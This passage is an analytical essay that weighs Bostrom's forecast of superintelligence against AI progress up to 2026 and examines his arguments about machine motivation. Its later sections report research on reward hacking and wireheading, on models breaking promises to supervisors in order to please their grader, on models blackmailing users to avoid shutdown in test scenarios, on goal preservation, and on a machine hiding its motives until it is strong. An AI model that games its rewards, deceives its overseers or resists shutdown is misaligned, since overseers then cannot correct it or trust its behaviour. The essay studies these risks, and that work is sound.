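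This does not strictly contradict the essay, whose deadline falls four or five years later. Someone could put the chance at 45% by 2033 and 52% by 2038. But both statements hold only if the chance passes 50% within those few years, and Bostrom remarked in 2005 and again in 2008 that general AI had seen no major breakthrough. It seems likelier that he had become somewhat less confident, although he never withdrew the earlier figure in the paper.

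For *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on other people's estimates. He and Müller invited 549 people to take a survey, and 170 answered. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean year for a 50% chance was later, 2081, because some respondents named years centuries away.

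*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects to the sample. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* points out that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and were the keenest to reply. The objection is sound, and it is possible to see how much it matters. The 29 leading researchers gave a median of 2050 for even odds, ten years later than the conference group. (AI Impacts lists 2040 for both, apparently because its table repeats the combined figures in the wrong row.)

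The survey also asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. Since the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, a typical respondent must have thought the essay's forecast would probably fail.

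In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought these medians put too little probability on late dates. A 10% chance of not having human-level machine intelligence by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low to him. His 1997 forecast was therefore bolder than his 2014 one, and by late 2026 most of the evidence had shifted in favor of the earlier forecast.

Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes Bostrom as saying "It's all happening now" and that the speed of recent developments had impressed him. He thought the world was on track towards artificial general intelligence, but he gave no new date in these remarks.

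### AI in December 2026

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. People with the relevant skills do each task first, and a model's time horizon is how long they take on tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

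METR's trend is more robust than its individual time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

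Models do less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results matter for the essay's forecast, which included wisdom.

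AI agents are similarly uneven at everyday research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An earlier OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), announced an automated "research intern" and set March 2028 as the company's target for an automated researcher. People at OpenAI still decide which questions to pursue and which results to trust.

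The writer Ramez Naam makes the most forceful criticism of the trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates derived from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the tasks that models manage in OpenAI's own research, and 41 times as long as those at Google. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would be a lag of only about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October, which would mean the gap is widening. Five months is a short period for judging a trend, but the size of the gap is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any three-day job.

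In mathematics, AI has gone beyond tasks that people have already done. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, appeared in November 2026. Armstrong and colleagues had used this problem to illustrate a discovery nobody could date in advance.

### The feedback loop

Bostrom argued in 1998 that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI. Human-level machines would help build better machines, which would help build even better ones. Even without new software, a machine that thinks like a person would think twice as fast once hardware speed doubled. Once one machine had mastered a field, others could copy its skill without repeating the training.

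The first part of this loop seems to have started before AI reached human level. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

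Lifland and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, substantially revised their forecasts because of the estimate. They convert it to a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, an outcome to which the most aggressive of their earlier models gave less than a 4% chance. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on its assessment, reaches a similar result. She writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this simple extrapolation naive.

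Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop will be so strong. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, he says the two disagree about what happens when computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects better AI to keep finding more efficient ways to use the same resources, so that research keeps accelerating. Erdil gives such a runaway process a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

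On Kokotajlo's view, Bostrom's forecast will probably come true about ten years before its deadline. On Erdil's view it would be close, since his median for full automation falls only two or three years after the deadline, although full automation is not the same as superintelligence.

Recent experience gives some support to the faster forecasts. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress, and that only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But these predictions were about measures such as benchmark scores and revenue, and someone who underestimated those could still be right that the last steps to superintelligence are harder.

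### What would count as a hit

Whether the forecast comes true may depend on which definition one applies. Bostrom has used several, and other forecasters have added their own.

| Source | What the machine must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| The essay (1997–98) | Drastically outperform "in every way" | The best humans of the time |
| The companion paper (1998) | Be much smarter in practically every field | The best human brains |
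| Müller and Bostrom's survey | Greatly surpass performance in most professions | Every human |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Greatly exceed performance in virtually all domains of interest | Humans |
| Lifland and colleagues (2026) | Do better at virtually all tasks | Top human experts |

Taken literally, the essay's wording is the hardest to satisfy, because it would not be met if some person remained better in even one field. Bostrom probably did not mean it so strictly. He put "presumably" before art, literature and social skills, and the wording in the companion paper, from the same period, is "practically every field". The fairest test is therefore the looser one, with science and general wisdom as firm requirements. The milestone that Lifland and colleagues forecast would still fall short of it, because it requires AI only to be better than the experts, not better by a wide margin.

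The essay measures superintelligence against "present-day humans", so the test does not get harder as AI makes people more capable. It also allows any kind of system, including a large network of computers or a human brain improved by drugs or electronics. But the companion paper excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them. A large team of AI agents might or might not qualify under that rule, though it would have a stronger case if people could consult it as one mind and it could answer in any field.

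By this standard nobody had built a superintelligence by December 2026. The forecast will have come true if, by September 2038, a system makes discoveries well beyond those of the best scientists and gives clearly better advice than the wisest people on questions without checkable answers. It will have failed if AI remains far ahead in mathematics and programming but mediocre in judgment, however much it has changed the world. It will also have failed if a deliberate halt to development prevents superintelligence, since Bostrom attached no condition to the forecast. In the companion paper he argued that any attempt to stop development would probably fail because of commercial and military demand, even if nobody could guarantee that the machines would be safe.

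Whether or not superintelligence arrives in time, the result would not settle how good a forecaster Bostrom was, because "more than 50%" leaves a large chance of the opposite outcome. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If Bostrom meant 55%, he would score about 0.20 if superintelligence arrived in time and 0.30 if it did not. A sceptic who had said 5% in 1997 would score 0.90 if it arrived in time and almost zero if it did not.

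## What a superintelligence would want: the essay, the later book and evidence from current AI

Bostrom thought motives would matter more as technology advanced, because the desires of more powerful agents have more effect on the world. In the essay he worked through one example of machine motivation, which he called "naive, oversimplified and very preliminary".

### The machine that can please itself

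Bostrom calls a superintelligence autopotent if it has full power over its own machinery and understands its own design about as well as a superb future neuroscientist might understand a brain. It might rewire itself with a robot arm or rewrite its own program. He thinks superintelligences will tend to become autopotent, either because people let them or because they are cunning enough to manage it anyway.

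Suppose people try to motivate this system with pleasure and pain. They ask it to solve a hard physics problem and arrange for it to feel pleasure when it succeeds. If pleasure is what it ultimately wants, it can get it much more easily by switching it on directly, at maximum intensity and for as long as it likes, and forgetting about physics. Bostrom concludes that "no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist". Researchers now call this behaviour wireheading. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively, as Africa and Ting (2025) recall in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*

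Bostrom's remedy is to give the machine a goal in the outside world. If its final goal is that the physics problem be solved, it has no reason to make itself feel good or believe that it has succeeded, because neither would solve the problem. He adds that pleasure could still play some part if the designers included the value "don't rewire your own motivation centre!"

The argument works, but "stable" seems the wrong word. A machine that has switched on permanent pleasure is useless to its owners, but it is still an egoistic hedonist, and nothing in the argument would make it stop being one. Bostrom also assumes, in a parenthesis, that the machine is convinced its human supervisors will not interfere. If it expected interference, it would have a motive to prevent it, and he does not pursue this in the essay.

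The rule against rewiring also has gaps. A machine could obey the rule and still fake the evidence that triggers its reward, or persuade a person to rewire it. If the machine really had a goal about the outside world, that goal would rule out these tricks as well.

### Reward or task

Bostrom's argument starts from a machine whose ultimate goal is its reward, but training a system with rewards does not guarantee that it will have this goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been, so neither collecting the coin nor getting reward had become its goal.

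If a system does aim at its reward, the case for wireheading is easy to prove. Africa and Ting distinguish the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the implemented reward, which a system receives on the basis of observations. Let the implemented reward run from 0 to 1 at each step. Suppose that manipulating the observations always earns 1, and that honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, permanent manipulation is worth

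1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

One step of honest work followed by permanent manipulation is worth at most *r* + γ / (1 − γ), which is at least 1 − *r* less than manipulating from the start. Manipulation therefore earns more reward however patient the system is. This formalizes Bostrom's physics example and makes explicit the assumptions that manipulation is always possible and that honest work never earns the maximum reward. But the proof only identifies the best strategy for collecting reward, which a real system may never learn.

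Africa and Ting tested whether two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, would learn it. Each model classified film reviews, did simple arithmetic and summarised news stories over 500 rounds of training. In one version, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In another, the model also graded its own work, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward.

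The result was clearest for summaries. When Llama graded itself for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Quality here means overlap with a reference summary, not the percentage of correct answers. Self-grades for summaries were about 0.55 too high when they did not determine the reward and about 0.92 too high when they did. A model can learn to inflate its grades and still do the task, as Mistral did when it got 75% of its arithmetic right.

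Both models could have behaved this way without wanting anything. The training method makes any output that earns a reward more likely, and the experimenters had made one output, a top grade, always earn a reward. The experiment is good evidence that a model will learn such a shortcut in training if it is easy to reach, but it tells us little about what goal, if any, the model ends up with.

Højmark and colleagues, at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, came closer to measuring a goal. They asked whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its answers in training. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty,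 and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party preferred but never how an AI behaves, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then cannot finish its task without it. The models came from two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They broke the promise at these rates:

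| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, then, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it thought would score well. Højmark and colleagues concede that some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could have favoured one party. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time. They also applied it to a model that another group had trained in reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, such as by cheating on software tests. On harmless choices of programming style, the grader's preferences shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the reward hacker's by 86. According to their shorter account, *Measuring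 Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a second model with weaker reward-hacking habits shifted far less.

These results give some support to Bostrom's starting assumption, because training with rewards can push a system towards caring about reward. But a model that tries to please its grader still produces the work the grader wants to see, so it is not yet the hedonist the essay describes. It may also want approval only as a means, for instance to avoid modification, and the method cannot distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models mostly do the latter.

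Today's models are also far from autopotent. They cannot rewrite themselves at will, and their developers have the power over their motives that Bostrom imagined the machine itself would have. The experiments can therefore show which tendencies training produces, but not what a system would do once nobody could stop it from acting on them. For example, a model that cared about its grader's approval might keep earning it, or might take over the grader.

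### Putting a goal into a machine

A machine can in principle have a goal about the world itself, even though it knows the world only through its own measurements. If it plans ahead, it can predict what the world will be like after each action and judge the prediction by its present goal. Faking a measurement then scores badly, because in the predicted world the physics problem is still unsolved. Similarly, a parent who wants a child to be safe would not take a pill that merely produced the belief that the child was safe.

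Getting the goal into the machine is harder. Developers can reward only what they can observe, and as long as the scoring is accurate, a system that seeks a good score behaves exactly like one that aims to do good work. Højmark and colleagues point out that training then has nothing to penalise. When a score-seeking system misbehaves, training against the misbehaviour may only teach it more about what its graders reward.

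Even a goal that is truly about the world can be the wrong one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls one form of this perverse instantiation, in which a machine satisfies its goal in a way its programmers never intended. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into smiles. *Superintelligence 12*, notes on the book for a reading group, answers the objection that such an intelligent machine would know what its programmers meant. It would know, but its goal would still be to make people smile, not to do what the programmers meant. The 1997 remedy stops the machine from cheating on its goal but doesn't ensure that anyone has described the goal correctly.

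Developers of language models now try to shape a model's character with examples and explanations rather than write its goals as formulas, with mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older versions of the company's Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though advising someone else is a very different task. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It seems good conduct can carry over to new situations,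 but developers cannot yet rely on this.

### One destination or many

In the essay, Bostrom hoped to predict the far future without knowing what any particular machine or government would want. His track hypothesis is that civilisations roughly like ours have only one or a few long-run destinations. He argues that technology makes it easier to get what we desire, and that drugs or brain implants will also let people choose their desires, so what they desire will depend on which desires they want to have. If only a few of these preferences have powerful supporters, civilisation can end up in only a few places. Bostrom lists six candidates "out of the hat", including maximum pleasure, religious or other deep experience, maximum reproduction, and annihilation, which could happen without anyone choosing it.

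He illustrates the idea with a story he admits is somewhat ludicrous. In every civilisation like ours, one of two religions emerges, each about equally likely. That religion uses electrodes and drugs to keep its believers and win converts, takes over the planet, and then fills space with giant centrifuges that spin inscriptions in praise of its god.

The strong convergence hypothesis is the further claim that all sufficiently advanced civilisations behave alike. Bostrom uses it to explain why nobody has colonised our part of space. If there were a sound reason not to colonise, every superintelligence might discover it, and then either seize power or explain the reason so clearly that any government would agree.

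Bostrom (2012) gives the best reply to this in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Two superintelligences could agree about every fact and still act differently because one had the goal of solving physics problems and the other of counting the grains of sand on a beach. A reason not to colonise space would therefore influence only the superintelligences whose goals it served.

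Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is his answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and want to do it. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, he argues, a machine could be superb at planning and still be unable to grasp them. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit calls this irrational, and Bostrom replies that it need not be unintelligent. The narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend, though philosophers can still say that such a machine is not fully rational. It is still the right definition for forecasting, because a machine that plans well is powerful even if it isn't fully rational.

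Bostrom allows exceptions for very simple systems, which could not hold very complex goals, and for minds that urgently want to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long. The more important limit is that the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. If a handful of companies train their systems on much the same human writing by much the same methods, the systems may well end up with similar goals. The track hypothesis is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but the strong convergence hypothesis is compatible with it only if the reason that every superintelligence discovers serves nearly any goal.

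Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis may offer reasons of that kind. It holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar means. Nearly any agent with plans for the future has a reason to survive so that it can carry them out, and more resources help with nearly any goal. He had already used this reasoning in 1997, when he wrote that "whatever a civilisation values, it can have more of it" by colonising space. But this suggests that superintelligences would all expand, the opposite of what the strong convergence hypothesis was meant to explain.

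Keeping one's goals is another of these common means, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. It therefore has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. In 1997 Bostrom wanted designers to add a value against rewiring. By 2012 he expected most advanced agents to resist changes to their final goals even without such a value, apart from special cases such as an agent that changes a goal to win the trust of others. The safeguard he had proposed now looked like a danger, because a machine that protects its goals will also protect any mistake its designers made in them.

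Current models have behaved in ways that fit the prediction about survival. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall finding the previous year that, in experimental scenarios, models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were artificial, and the models might have picked up this behaviour from stories about threatened machines without reasoning about their goals.

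Instrumental convergence also changes the wireheading argument. In the essay, the machine that pleases itself loses interest in the world and becomes harmless. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that it might still need the world, to make sure that the reward never stops. An extension of Africa and Ting's sum illustrates this. With γ at 0.99, permanent maximum reward is worth 100. If there is a 1% chance before each later step that someone switches the machine off for good, the value falls to about 50. The machine could nearly double its expected reward by making itself safe from people, and it might go on to gather energy and spare hardware and build defences against ever smaller risks. The book calls the general problem infrastructure profusion, which *Malignant AI failure mode* defines as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the cost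 of humanity's potential. The danger depends on how far ahead the machine looks, because one that cared only about the present moment would have no reason to defend itself.

### From open questions to the central problem

In 1997 Bostrom saw nanotechnology as the main threat. He asked whether a superintelligence could outwit people who had taken strict precautions, and whether one superintelligence could control another, but did not try to answer. He came to see these questions as urgent well before his book on superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful and that its designers would determine its original motives, so it was crucial to make those motives friendly to humans.

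By 2014 he had made control the central problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom is astonished that most pioneers of AI gave no serious thought to safety. He takes up the questions he had left open in 1997, examining ways to limit what a machine can do and ways to choose what it wants. He also warns that a machine might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong, which would make it hard to test a machine's motives by watching what it does.

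He used the word "autopotent" again in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved humanity's practical problems. This time the autopotent beings are people, who can reshape their own minds and bodies at will. In the essay he wrote that people who play golf for fun would give it up if they could have much more fun by stimulating their brains directly. In the book he values pleasure highly but asks what else could give such people's lives worth and purpose. His answers include activities done for their own sake and goals people set themselves, as in games.

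Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people should wait before building a superintelligence. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ageing, which a superintelligence might cure. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

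Suppose, for illustration, that someone can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence, and 1,000 years with it if it does not kill everyone. Building it then raises their life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe is above 96%. A little under 1% of the world's population dies during each year of waiting, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about a percentage point or more. If researchers learn most about safety once they can study the finished system, a short pause at that point works best.

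The calculation counts only people who are already alive. *Superintelligence* concludes that reducing existential risk is our principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view. On that view, the loss of all future generations would outweigh almost any harm from waiting. Bostrom's advice could therefore change even if his opinion of the machines did not. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he wrote that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well but had set it aside, and that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. Despite these caveats, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper in *Full speed ahead* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

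Häggström's label fits the advice to move quickly better than it fits the pause. But the pause helps only if researchers can use it to find out what the machine wants, and Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt they could. A machine that cared only about its graders' approval might do very well on every test of its motives.
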